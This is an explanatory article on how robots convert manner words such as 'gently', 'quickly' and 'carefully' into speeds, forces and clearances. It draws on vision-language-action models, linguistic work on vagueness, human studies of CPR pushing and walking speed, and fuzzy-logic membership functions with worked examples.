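# How robots turn words like "gently", "quickly" and "carefully" into force, speed and clearance

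## What a manner word asks a robot to change

A manner word is a word or phrase that describes how to carry out an action, such as "gently", "quickly", "carefully" or "a bit harder". To obey "gently", a robot has to convert the word into numbers that can control its motors, such as a speed in metres per second or a grip force in newtons. Researchers call linking a word to something measurable "grounding". Their methods range from curves that an engineer draws by hand to neural networks that learn from recordings of robots at work.

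Most of the command "gently put the wine glass on the shelf" describes a goal, and a photograph taken afterwards can show whether the robot achieved it. "Gently" describes the motion and forces the robot should use to get there. The photograph would look the same whether the robot lowered the glass silently or banged it down without breaking it.

### The numbers behind a motion

A robot's controller sets motion and force using a small number of values called action parameters. Seven of these parameters matter for manner words.

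| Action parameter | Unit | In the wine-glass command |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | m/s | How fast the hand carries the glass |
| Acceleration | m/s² | How abruptly the hand starts and stops |
| Jerk | m/s³ | How abruptly the acceleration itself changes, which people feel as a jolt |
| Grip force | N | How hard the fingers squeeze |
| Force on the surroundings | N | How hard the foot of the glass presses on the shelf |
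| Stiffness | N/m | How strongly the arm resists a push off its path |
| Clearance | m | How far the glass stays from the other glasses |

Force and speed can vary separately, up to a point. A robot putting a glass on a shelf can move slowly and still squeeze the glass hard enough to break it. *Bi-MoDe* (2026), a method for teaching robots by demonstration, therefore has separate settings for speed and intensity of contact. But a faster-moving glass hits the shelf harder, so "gently" will usually lower the speed too, at least for the last few centimetres.

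Stiffness is probably the least familiar of the seven. Under suitable control, a robot arm behaves like a spring. When something pushes it a distance x off its path, it pushes back with a force F = k · x, where k is the stiffness. In *Imp-ACT* (2026), a learned controller adjusts k along the direction of motion while the arm wipes a surface or inserts a plug, and holds it at 200 newtons per metre in the other two directions. At that stiffness, if a shelf is one centimetre higher than the robot estimated, the arm presses on it with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a wine glass. At 2,000 newtons per metre, it would press with 20 newtons. The learned stiffness in *Imp-ACT* kept changing throughout a wiping run, so a single "gentle" stiffness for a whole task may be too crude.

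What a word can change also depends on the controller, the program that compares wanted with measured values many times a second and corrects the motors. Under position control the target is a place. A common version, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, pushes in proportion to the remaining distance and brakes in proportion to the speed v:

push = k_p · (x_target − x) − k_d · v

If the shelf blocks the way to the target, the robot never reaches it and keeps pushing. Grippers have a similar problem. *Tacinf* (2026), a system for training robots with touch sensors, compares grips that aim at a set force with plain open-and-close commands. The plain "close" command, which had no force target, produced a higher peak force than the firmest regulated grip.

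Force control makes a force the target, say 4 newtons on the stem of the glass, and the fingers close until the sensor reads 4. This works in contact and badly outside it, because a hand in empty air never meets the force and keeps going. Admittance control combines the two ideas. The robot follows planned positions, but the controller shifts each commanded position according to the difference between wanted and measured force. In the simplest form, with the positive direction pointing down into the shelf:

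x_command = x_plan + (F_wanted − F_measured) / k

Suppose the wanted force is 2 newtons, the sensor reads 6, and k is 400 newtons per metre. The shift is (2 − 6)/400 = −0.01 metres, so the hand rises one centimetre. Fuller versions add damping and a virtual mass so that the hand gives way smoothly. An engineer can make the landing gentler by lowering either the wanted force or k.

Many newer robots get their planned positions from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers start with a network that already relates pictures to text, then train it to predict the next commands in recordings of robots. Each recording is a sequence of camera images, joint positions and commands with an instruction attached. The π0.7 model has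 about 5 billion parameters and predicts 50 steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of its robots. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 steps, then the model predicts again. A simple PD controller carries out the model's commands for the joints or the hand. A robot built this way has no direct setting for force, so any gentleness has to come from the choice of positions.

### Why the word fixes no number

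Gentleness comes in degrees, and the word "gently" doesn't specify the degree at which it begins. Linguists call such words gradable. Morzycki (2013), in *Adverbs*, ties most adverbs ending in -ly to gradable predicates, and lists "softly" and "tightly" among those that describe the manner of an event. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, explains "tall" as "taller than t", where t is a threshold that the word leaves open. One can model t as a draw from a bell curve, for instance one centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that "tall" applies to a man is then about 16% at 175 centimetres, 50% at 180 and 84% at 185. People disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about the borderline cases in the middle of that range. The model also fits "gently" if force replaces height and the curve is reversed, so that the word becomes less likely to apply as force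 rises. A landing at half a newton surely counts as gentle, one at 50 newtons surely doesn't, and somewhere in between there is no right answer.

A word like this still carries information. On Égré's account, hearing that someone is tall makes greater heights more probable without ruling out any height. "Gently" would likewise make low forces more probable without ruling any out. It also lets people give a truthful instruction when they don't know the number, and hardly anyone knows how many newtons a wine glass can take. *Bi-MoDe* stresses that language is an ambiguous way to specify a continuous quantity. A numeric dial avoids that ambiguity, but it only helps users who know where to set it.

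The threshold moves with the comparison class, the set of cases against which people judge the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that 1.8 metres can be tall among one people and not among another. Corfield's *Davidson on events* gives the philosopher Donald Davidson's example for actions, in which a person swims the Channel in 15 hours, which is slow for a crossing but not for a swim. A robot constantly faces this ambiguity. A hand speed of ten centimetres a second may be slow for moving an object but brisk for setting down crystal, and the command doesn't specify which description to use.

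Some words don't even specify which parameter they concern. Égré calls this multidimensionality, meaning that the choice of features and their weights is vague, as well as the threshold. "Carefully", for example, could mean lower speed, wider clearance, a lighter touch, or some mixture. In *TempoBridge*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that sorts tempo words into fast and slow using the internal signals of a VLA. It labelled "rapidly" as fast 98.3% of the time, but "carefully" as slow only 57.9% of the time. They count the remainder as errors, which seems a little harsh, since a robot that keeps its usual speed but stays well clear of other objects is being careful too. Morzycki separates manner adverbs from subject-oriented ones such as "deliberately" and "reluctantly", which imply something about whoever is acting. "Carefully" plausibly describes both a way of moving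 and an attentive mover, and sensors can detect only the way of moving.

A manner word may also apply to only part of a task. Lee and colleagues give the example "quickly pick up the object, then slowly place it on the target", where no single setting is right for the whole motion. Similarly, "gently" in the wine-glass command might cover the whole carry or mainly the landing, though the grip presumably has to be gentle throughout. Some adverbs that look like manner words describe the result instead. In "chop coarsely", one of Morzycki's examples, "coarsely" describes the pieces, so it is part of the goal and could be checked from a photograph.

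"Quickly" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either at high speed or soon. Égré distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity by how far apart the possible interpretations are. The possible thresholds of a vague word lie close together, like 185 and 186 centimetres for "tall", whereas the meanings of an ambiguous word usually lie far apart. Word order helps somewhat in English. "Quickly, put the glass on the shelf" sounds like a request to start now, while "put the glass on the shelf quickly" sounds more like a request for speed. A robot with the wrong threshold moves a bit too fast or too slow, and a correction can fix that. But if it picks the wrong meaning, it moves the glass too fast when the user only wanted it to start now, and adjusting the threshold won't help.

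### A function with three kinds of output

All this fits into one line. Grounding a manner word means computing

θ = f(w, v, o, u, s)

where w is the word, v the verb, o the object, u the user, s the situation, and θ the list of action parameters. Each argument matters. Change the verb to "wipe", and "gently" concerns steady pressure on a surface. With a steel mug in place of the glass, the tolerable grip rises. Another user may draw the line elsewhere, and a crowded shelf makes clearance matter more than it did. An intensifier such as "very" changes w and moves the result further along the same scale. No practical system computes the whole function from scratch, and much of the difference between methods lies in which arguments they ignore.

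The function can return three kinds of output. One is a set point, which is a target value for the controller. *Tacinf* works roughly this way, tying "firmly" and "tightly" to 100% of a reference grip force, and "gently" and "softly" to 25% or 10% of it. In *Tabero* (2026), which pairs the same four adverbs with grip force, the average measured force was 32.4 newtons for the firm words and 3.7 newtons for the gentle ones.

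A multiplier scales the current value. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that doubles its present velocity for "faster" and halves its present force for "gentler", unless the wording suggests a larger or smaller change. Lee and colleagues multiply a VLA's commanded hand movements by 1.3 for fast and 0.7 for slow in every task. The model's ordinary motion already reflects the verb and the object, so scaling it produces motion that is roughly fast or slow for that particular task. Any faults in the ordinary motion remain.

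A limit is a value the robot may not pass, whatever else the instruction contains. "Gently" could cap the force on the shelf at 5 newtons, and the cap would still apply if the user added "and hurry up".

A set point, a multiplier and a limit are easy to confuse because they often give the same result. Suppose a robot normally carries a glass at 0.4 metres per second, and "gently" means a set point of 0.2, a multiplier of one half, or a limit of 0.2. All three give 0.2. Now suppose the robot is already moving at 0.1, perhaps because the shelf is crowded. The set point doubles the speed, which makes no sense for "gently". The multiplier reduces it to 0.05, and the limit leaves it unchanged. A limit or a multiplier therefore looks safer for speed. For grip, an upper limit alone isn't enough, because it would allow a grip of zero and the robot would drop the glass. *Tacinf* describes its 10%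 setting as a regime where slippage is likely, so a gentle grip needs a minimum force as well as a maximum.

### What the recordings leave out

A VLA could in principle learn the whole function from examples, but the examples mostly don't contain it. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) observes that many VLAs use language mainly to state the goal, by identifying an object and its desired place or condition. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, likewise counts a task as complete when the state of the world matches the intent of the instruction. The speed of the motion then comes from whoever gave the demonstrations, as *TempoVLA* (2026) points out. When Lee and colleagues added "quickly" and "slowly" to the instructions of an unmodified VLA, the speeds in successful trials differed in the requested direction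 52.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model that ignored both words.

For *FineVLA* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues pooled 972,247 recordings from ten open datasets, whose labels typically give only the goal, such as "pick up the cup", and selected 47,159 to describe in more detail. A vision-language model drafted a step-by-step account of each video and human annotators corrected it, which raised the average label length from 9.3 words to 96.8. The new labels cover ten aspects of execution, including which arm acts, where it makes contact, from which side it approaches and what path it takes. On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on an equal mix of detailed and goal-level instructions scored 62.7 out of 100, against 49.9 for one trained on goal-level instructions alone, and violations of the instruction fell from 34% to 12%. Scores for the requested approach direction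 rose from 60 to 78, but those for the requested arm rose only from 60 to 64.

The ten aspects do not include speed or force. The closest are the direction, shape and extent of the path, and the type of grasp. Force is missing partly because the annotation prompt allows only visible facts, and a camera seldom shows how hard a gripper squeezes. Speed is visible, but the selection step tends to filter out variation in it. Hu and colleagues found near-duplicates with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align two recordings, so the same path at two speeds looks almost identical. The appendix to *FineVLA* lists recordings that differ only in speed as redundant, and the procedure keeps just two or three from each cluster. This is sensible for a collection meant to show varied strategies on a fixed annotation budget, but it discards the pairs that would be most useful for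 teaching "slowly".

π0.7 is a partial exception. Ai and colleagues attach to each recording its length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a flag for mistakes, and the trained model accepts the same labels as part of its instructions. A user can therefore ask for a faster run, but by giving a step count for the whole task, and 500 steps is ten seconds on most of these robots. That is too coarse to separate a gentle landing from a hard one, and none of the labels records force.

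## What people do when told to be gentle, quick or firm

Laboratory experiments can show what force or speed people attach to a manner word, because researchers give an instruction such as "push down firmly" or "walk fast" and measure the response. Robot recordings rarely show this. Most of the experiments come from medicine and psychology, but they are relevant to how robot designers interpret such words. Designers can turn "firmly" into a set point, which assumes that people mean roughly the same force by it, or into a multiplier, which assumes only that people change their usual force by roughly the same proportion.

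### Pressing hard

Some of the most careful measurements of how people respond to force words come from research on emergency calls. When a caller reports that someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher explains how to give chest compressions, which should be 50 to 60 millimetres deep. To test the wording of these instructions, researchers have volunteers press on a manikin that records depth. The manikin's chest resists roughly like a spring, so depth is a fair measure of force.

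*Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 42 studies, including a trial of two wordings with 332 people. The 168 people told to "push down firmly 2 inches" (51 millimetres) pressed the chest down 29.7 millimetres on average, while the 164 told to "push as hard as you can" reached 36.4. In a trial of instructions for resuscitating a child, with 64 people per wording, people also came closer to two inches when told to push "as hard as you can" (43 millimetres) than when told to push two inches (36 millimetres).

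*'Push as Hard as You Can' Instruction for Telephone Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Novosad, Roth and colleagues, 2014) compared nearly the same phrases and found hardly any difference in compression depth, with 44.1 millimetres for "push down firmly 5 cm" and 46.1 for "push as hard as you can". But it tested only 13 people per phrase. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −6.9 to 10.8 millimetres, includes the 6.7 found in the bigger trial, so the two results don't really conflict.

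Their figures for spread are more useful. Among people who heard "firmly 5 cm", the standard deviation was 13.0 millimetres between individuals and 6.7 millimetres within the same individual over ten minutes. Squaring these gives variances of 169 and 45, so nearly four-fifths of the variation came from differences between people. Changing the phrase moved the average by only 2 millimetres. For "as hard as you can", the standard deviation was 9.0 millimetres between individuals and 10.3 within the same individual, perhaps because people tired.

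Adding a number to "firmly" did little to make people accurate. For *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* (2017), Asai, Fukushima and colleagues recruited 23 people at a shopping mall in Japan, and dispatchers asked them to push hard enough to move the chest more than 5 centimetres. The median depth was 3.3 centimetres, and the middle half of the group pushed between 2.5 and 4.05 centimetres.

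Most people can't accurately judge 5 centimetres. In *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 100 adults without recent training tried to draw a 50-millimetre line and to push a loose plate and a manikin's chest down by the same distance. Only 25 drew a line between 45 and 55 millimetres long, while 26 landed in that range with the plate and 35 with the chest. The average chest compression was 44.5 millimetres, with a standard deviation of 10.7, and looking at a printed 50-millimetre line changed the average by just 0.2 millimetres. The correlation between the length of a person's line and the depth of their compression was only 0.17, so people who drew longer lines didn't reliably press deeper. A robot can hit 50 millimetres far more accurately than any of these volunteers, but someone still has to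 specify that depth.

Repeating the instruction or wording it more insistently didn't make people push deeper in an Austrian trial with eight people in each of four groups. Chen and colleagues list mean compression depths of 43 millimetres for the standard "push down firmly 5 cm", 32 when the dispatcher repeated it every 20 seconds, 20 for a more insistent wording, and 22 when the dispatcher repeated that wording. The trial's original results, in the same order, were 35, 25, 31 and 31 millimetres after subtracting the depth at which people kept leaning on the chest between compressions. The last two figures in Chen's list look wrong, because a net depth can't exceed the total depth. The standard wording produced the deepest compressions in both versions, but the groups were too small for the order of the other three to mean much.

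Small groups can differ this much even when the force words are identical. Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023), in *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, changed only the question about whether the patient was breathing. The 27 people who heard the new question pressed to a depth of 53.1 millimetres, and the 14 who heard the old one pressed to 46.7. They did not assign people at random, and they suggest that the difference may be due to chance. The difference is about as large as the gap between "firmly 2 inches" and "as hard as you can" in the 332-person trial, which is a good reason to trust that trial more than the small ones.

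"Harder" is a different sort of word because it is relative to what the person is already doing. Gehlen, Brokmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of different intervals of verbal motivation during dispatcher-assisted CPR*, randomly assigned 159 people to three equal groups for eight minutes of chest compressions. Those who got only the standard instructions had a median depth of 42.9 millimetres. Those who also heard "Push harder, do not relent!" once a minute had a median of 51.7. With the same command every 30 seconds, the median was 48.1, which was not reliably different from the result with no command. Both groups that heard the command also heard a metronome, so the extra depth can't be attributed to the words alone.

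The minute-by-minute results suggest that "harder" mainly kept people from pressing less deeply as time went on. Without the command, the median depth dropped below 50 millimetres after two minutes and stayed there. With the command once a minute, it stayed between 50 and 60 millimetres until the seventh minute. Depth still varied from person to person, with the middle half of the once-a-minute group ranging from 44.7 to 62.9 millimetres.

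### Touching lightly

People use much smaller forces when they feel a surface with their fingertips. *Contact forces in roughness discrimination* (Roberts, Loomes and colleagues, 2020) reports two earlier experiments in which people chose how much force to use when feeling textures. In the 1974 experiment, people told to use "normal" force used between 0.17 and 1.70 newtons, with a mean of about 0.66. In the 2000 experiment, people told to use a "comfortable" force used between 0.79 and 1.41 newtons, with a mean of about 1.

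The firmest "normal" touch was thus ten times as strong as the lightest, while the firmest "comfortable" touch was less than twice as strong as the lightest. This is only weak evidence that "comfortable" is the more precise word, because different people took part in the two experiments and a range tends to widen as more people join the sample.

Roberts and colleagues set a target of 1 newton and allowed anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Their 14 participants averaged 1.03 newtons when sliding a finger and 1.18 when pressing, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 between people. People can apply similar light forces when the experimenter sets the target, so the tenfold range for "normal" seems to reflect real differences in what people choose and not just clumsiness.

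In *Temporal Modulations of Contact Force during Haptic Surface Exploration* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2016), young adults felt faint grooves in discs through a plastic cover and turned each disc until its grooves lay horizontal. They were given no instruction about force and pressed as hard as they liked. Personal averages ranged from about 4 to 25 newtons across the 39 people with usable recordings. Making the grooves harder to feel also raised the average force, but by less. In one group of 20, it rose from about 7 newtons on the easiest disc to a peak of about 12.

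People who pressed hard on the easy discs mostly pressed hard on the difficult ones too. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people's relative force stayed stable across different tasks. This is encouraging for a robot that learns one user's scale on a few tasks and applies it to others. However, some participants seemed to increase their force greatly as the discs got more difficult, while others stayed near a personal average, so a single multiplier for "a more difficult disc" would fit neither group well.

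Whether a press counts as light or heavy can depend on the task. According to Mueller and colleagues, people typically press with about 7 to 40 newtons when they judge how soft something is, but with no more than about 3 newtons when they judge how rough it is.

### Walking quickly

The richest data on speed words come from walking. In *The effects of walking speed and mobile phone use*, Crowley, Vuillerme and colleagues (2021) asked 20 young adults to walk along an 80-metre corridor at a normal or a fast speed. The participants averaged 1.65 metres per second for "normal" and 2.00 for "fast", with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.19. This spread of about 10% compares with about 30% between people in Novosad and colleagues' "firmly 5 cm" group.

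The same people also walked while talking on a phone, at a normal speed of 1.54 metres per second and a fast speed of 1.81, and while texting, at 1.42 and 1.68. Their fast speed while texting was almost the same as their normal speed with nothing else to do, so no single speed for "fast" fits all three situations. But multiplying the normal speed in each situation by 1.2 gives all three fast speeds to within 0.04 metres per second.

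Krumpoch, Lindemann and colleagues (2020) tested 150 adults aged 71 to 93 in *The effect of different test protocols and walking distances on gait speed*. Over 8 metres with a running-in stretch, their usual speed averaged 1.20 metres per second. When told to walk as quickly and safely as possible without running, they averaged 1.52, which is still slower than the young adults' "normal". A speed that is quick for most 80-year-olds would be slow for the students, so what counts as quick depends on the comparison group. Speeds also varied within the older group, with individual usual speeds in the 4-metre version ranging from 0.25 to 2.01 metres per second.

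Krumpoch and colleagues mainly studied how the test method affects measured walking speed. Over 4 metres, usual speed averaged 1.23 metres per second when people were already walking as they entered the measured stretch and kept going past its end. It averaged 1.11 when they started from standing and stopped at the end. The difference was smaller over 8 metres (1.20 and 1.13) because speeding up and slowing down take up a smaller share of a longer walk.

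Most robot arm movements are much shorter than 4 metres, so this matters more for robots than for walkers. Suppose an arm accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2a = 0.125 metres to reach 0.5 metres per second and another 0.125 metres to stop. On a 25-centimetre reach, it moves at 0.5 metres per second only for an instant before braking. Raising its speed limit to 1 metre per second would not make the reach quicker, so the robot has to respond to "quickly" by raising its acceleration.

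Krumpoch and colleagues, citing other research, note that people walk faster in a supervised test than in daily life. Laboratory figures for "usual" or "normal" walking speed are therefore probably higher than everyday speeds.

### Moving gently or rudely

Psychologists have studied "gently" mostly by contrasting it with "rudely". The psychiatrist Daniel Stern called the manner of an action its "vitality form", a term several experiments use. In *Vitality Forms Expressed by Others Modulate Our Own Motor Response* (Di Cesare, De Stefani and colleagues, 2017), two actors asked for a bottle or offered one, by gesture, by voice or both. Their hands reached peak speeds of 1,593 millimetres per second when they asked rudely and 810 when they asked gently. When they offered the bottle, the peaks were 895 and 566. Ten volunteers watched or listened to the requests and correctly sorted at least 94%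 of them as rude or gentle, using symbols for anger and kindness.

Another 14 people then responded to the requests by moving a real bottle. The actors' manner slightly affected how they moved, although nobody asked them to be gentle or rude. Their peak hand speed was 2% to 7% higher after rude requests than after gentle ones, for example 648 against 613 millimetres per second when the actor offered the bottle silently. The effect on their fingers was larger, with the grip closing on the bottle 9% to 24% faster. For a robot designer, the actors' own movements are a better guide to the size of "gently" than these small differences, because these participants were reacting to someone else's manner and not following an instruction.

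In *The influence of vitality forms on action perception and motor response*, Lombardi, Zenzeri and colleagues (2021) recorded an actor moving a handle gently or rudely and used the recordings to program a robotic handle. The rude movement reached 22 centimetres to the side and lasted 0.8 seconds, while the gentle one reached 10 centimetres and lasted 3 seconds. Slowing down the rude movement would therefore have matched the gentle one's duration but not its smaller size. The robotic handle moved the arms of 18 participants gently or rudely, and in other trials they heard a gentle or rude voice. They then passed an object, and moved faster and farther after a rude request than a gentle one, whether it came through the handle or the voice.

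Observers, too, judge gentleness by more than speed. Di Cesare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched clips of someone passing objects at various speeds and rated either the speed or the manner. The speed ratings differed from the manner ratings, even though the clips were the same.

In *Humanoid facial expressions as a tool to study human behaviour* (2024), Lombardi, Sciutti and colleagues extended this work to a robot's movements. They transferred an actor's gentle and rude gestures to iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, and filmed the robot making them with a happy or an angry face. After each clip, 18 participants picked up a small ball and moved it towards the robot on the screen. Whether the robot's gesture was gentle or rude affected the peak speed, acceleration, height and duration of the participants' movements. The face affected the same measures,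 but only while participants were passing the ball, when they moved faster and lifted the hand higher after an angry face.

In a separate test, people judged the same gesture differently depending on the robot's face. A robot could therefore move exactly as a gentle person does and still seem rough to its user, and changing its speed and force would not fully fix that.

### Are ratios steadier than absolute values?

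If the ratio between people's responses to two words varied less than the responses themselves, it would be safer for a robot to treat a word like "gently" as a multiplier than as a fixed value. The table compares average responses to pairs of instructions.

| Wording or manner compared | People | Averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" and "normal" walking | 20 young adults | 2.00 and 1.65 m/s | 1.21 |
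| The same, talking on a phone | The same 20 | 1.81 and 1.54 m/s | 1.18 |
| The same, texting | The same 20 | 1.68 and 1.42 m/s | 1.18 |
| Quickest and usual walking, 8 m | 150 older adults | 1.52 and 1.20 m/s | 1.27 |
| Pushing "as hard as you can" and "firmly 2 inches" | 332 volunteers | 36.4 and 29.7 mm | 1.23 |
| Offering a bottle rudely and gently | 2 actors | 895 and 566 mm/s | 1.58 |
| Asking for a bottle rudely and gently | 2 actors | 1,593 and 810 mm/s | 1.97 |
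| Moving a handle rudely and gently | 1 actor | 22 cm in 0.8 s and 10 cm in 3 s | About 8 |

The walking ratios look steady, staying between 1.18 and 1.27 even though normal or usual speed varies from 1.20 to 1.65 metres per second. The pushing ratio falls in the same range, but that is probably a coincidence, because it compares an all-out push with a push made after an instruction that names a depth.

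Lee and colleagues speed up a VLA by a factor of 1.3 for fast tempo words, which is close to how much walkers speed up. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* doubles the speed for "faster", a much larger increase. But walkers have little room to double their speed, because many people would rather run than walk at around 2 metres per second. An arm moving a cup has more room to speed up, so human arm movements would be a fairer test of doubling.

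"Gently" has no such steady ratio. The same two actors slowed down by different proportions for two gestures with the same bottle, and the actor with the handle slowed down far more than either. No one in these experiments was asked to grip an object first gently and then firmly, so it is unclear whether the roughly ninefold difference between firm and gentle grips in *Tabero* resembles what a person would do.

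Even for walking, where the ratio of average maximum speed to average usual speed is steady, individuals' ratios can differ. In Krumpoch and colleagues' study, which timed people over 8 metres after a stretch to get up to speed, the slowest usual speed was 0.33 metres per second and the slowest maximum was 0.34. The person with that maximum can have sped up by only a few per cent, while the group average was 27%. Multiplying this person's usual speed by 1.27 would give a speed they couldn't reach.

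Neither walking study reports a ratio for each participant, so it isn't clear whether the ratios vary less from person to person than the young adults' speeds, which vary by about 10%. For now, the case for multipliers rests on how well they carry over between situations, such as walking with and without a phone. Whether they also carry over between users is an open question.

### Doing it and wanting it done

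All these measurements are of what people do with their own bodies, which may differ from what they want a robot to do. Someone who can walk at only 0.4 metres per second might want a robot to fetch the post much faster than that, but to carry hot soup more slowly. The volunteers who pressed 33 millimetres deep were trying to press more than 50, so a robot that copied them would also press too shallowly.

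People also get information from their own movements that they don't get by watching. Someone holding a wine glass can grip it lightly because they would feel it start to slip. They can't feel that when a robot holds the glass, so they might prefer a firmer grip or a slower carry than they would use themselves, or they might not care as long as the glass arrives. Measurements of people are still useful for choosing a first value and for spotting absurd ones, such as a "light touch" of 20 newtons on a surface that people stroke with 1. Finding out what users want from a robot takes a different kind of study, such as one where they draw a curve of how satisfied they would be at each speed.

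## Fuzzy logic: turning words into numbers by hand-set curves

Engineers were drawing curves for vague words long before robots learned from recordings. Their method, fuzzy logic, began with the engineer Lotfi Zadeh. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, so a speed of 0.8 metres per second is either fast or not fast. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) replaced this yes or no with a membership function, a curve that gives each thing a degree of membership from 0 to 1.

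Zadeh (1973), in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems*, gives "young" as an example. Everyone up to the age of 25 is young to degree 1, and after that the degree falls with age y:

μ_young(y) = 1 / (1 + ((y − 25)/5)²)

A person of 30 is young to degree 0.5, and a person of 35 to degree 0.2. An engineer can draw a curve for "fast" over speeds, or for "gently" over forces, in the same way.

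Zadeh treats membership itself as gradual, so these degrees are not probabilities. Égré's model of "tall", with its uncertain threshold, also produces a curve from 0 to 1, but the curve's height is the probability that the word applies. Lewis and Lawry (2016) take this second view in *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges*. A robot can use the same curve under either interpretation.

### "Very", "more or less" and "not"

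Zadeh next treated modifiers as arithmetic on the degree. "Not" subtracts it from 1. "Very" squares it, so a man who is old to degree 0.8 is very old to degree 0.64. The square root has the opposite effect, and engineers usually use it for "more or less" or "quite", although Lewis and Lawry note that Zadeh's own formula for "more or less" was more complicated. Because these operations can be chained, a few base curves can cover many phrases. "Not very small", for example, is 1 minus the square of the degree for "small".

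Zadeh conceded that "very" has no well-defined meaning in everyday use, and chose squaring because it is a simple operation that strengthens a word. Critics cited by Lewis and Lawry call the choice arbitrary and object that squaring leaves a value of 1 unchanged, so anything fully fast is also fully very fast. Zadeh defended this by saying that a "very square" thing is no different from a square one. That works for "square", which has an exact definition, but it seems wrong for speed, because two robots can both be clearly fast when only one is very fast.

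### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 1.2 metres per second. Its engineer decides that nothing below 0.4 is fast and everything from 1.0 upwards is fully fast, and joins the two points with a straight line:

μ_fast(v) = (v − 0.4) / 0.6, for v between 0.4 and 1.0

Squaring and taking the square root give the curves for the modified phrases.

| Speed (m/s) | "Fast" | "Very fast" | "More or less fast" |
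|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The motors need a single speed, so the curve has to be turned back into a number. A common way is to average all the speeds the robot can reach, weighting each by its degree:

v* = ∫ v · μ(v) dv / ∫ μ(v) dv

For "fast", the sloping part of the curve has an area of 0.3 centred on 0.8 metres per second, and the flat part has an area of 0.2 centred on 1.1. The average weighted by area is (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.1) / 0.5 = 0.92 metres per second. For "very fast", the area of the sloping part shrinks to 0.2 and its centre moves to 0.85, so the average is (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 1.1) / 0.4 = 0.975. For "more or less fast", the average is 0.87.

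"Very" makes this robot only 6% faster. Repeating it adds less each time, and the speed never passes 1.1, the middle of the flat part. Some engineers skip the averaging and take the middle of the range where the degree is highest. This gives 1.1 for both "fast" and "very fast", so "very" has no effect.

The robot also has to take account of its surroundings, which is where if-then rules come in. Say the engineer writes two:

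- If the user asks for "fast" and the path is clear, go at the "fast" speed.
- If the user asks for "fast" and the path is crowded, go at 0.3 metres per second.

"Clear" also needs a curve, which can rise from 0 when the robot has 1 metre free ahead to 1 when it has 3 metres. "Crowded" can then be defined as "not clear". With 2.5 metres free, the path is clear to degree 0.75 and crowded to degree 0.25. A simple rule system averages the speeds from the two rules using those weights, so "fast" gives 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.77 metres per second. If the user says "very fast", 0.975 replaces 0.92 and the commanded speed is 0.81 metres per second. As the space ahead shrinks to 1 metre, the commanded speed falls smoothly to 0.3.

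### Do people square?

Psychologists have tested Zadeh's arithmetic on people, though with sizes and probabilities rather than speeds. In the main experiment of *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language* (Hersh and Caramazza, 1976), 19 students saw 12 black squares, from 4 to 48 inches wide, and decided whether phrases such as "very large" applied to each. Hersh and Caramazza used the share of "yes" answers as the degree to which a phrase applied to a square.

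"Not" behaved much as Zadeh proposed, with an average error below 0.07. "Very" fitted his proposal less well. The curves for "large", "very large" and "very very large" had about the same slope and sat progressively further along the scale, whereas squaring a curve should make it steeper. Shifting the curve by about two squares in the series fitted the answers with an error of 0.061, against 0.074 for raising it to the best-fitting power. The difference was small, and Hersh and Caramazza preferred shifting partly because it was the more straightforward explanation.

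Moving two places up the series of squares added 4 inches to the width at the small end and 16 inches at the large end, but in most cases it made the square roughly one and a half times as wide. So "very" looks more like multiplying the width than adding a fixed number of inches.

The psychologist Norman Cliff had already reached a similar idea by another route. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of others, and found support in an earlier researcher's data. For Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, people rated phrases such as "extremely lovable" on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Hersh and Caramazza give the formula as

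rating = c · s + K

where c belongs to the adverb, s to the adjective, and K corrects for where the scale puts its zero. The formula predicted the ratings for all combinations of 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives very accurately, although K varied slightly with the adjective. That is 150 phrases described by about 26 numbers. It also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a value near zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves zero.

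Cliff's adverbs multiply the distance from neutral, so a robot designer who borrows this idea has to multiply the difference from the robot's usual speed. Suppose the usual speed is 0.5 metres per second, "fast" is 0.8, "slow" is 0.3, and "very" has a multiplier of 1.5. Then "very fast" is 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95, and "very slow" is 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Multiplying the speed itself by 1.5 would make "very slow" 0.45, which is faster than "slow". The multipliers from Cliff's ratings wouldn't transfer directly, because people were judging how favourable a phrase sounded. Nouwen also points to experiments in which words like "very" and "extremely" seem to add surprisingly little meaning.

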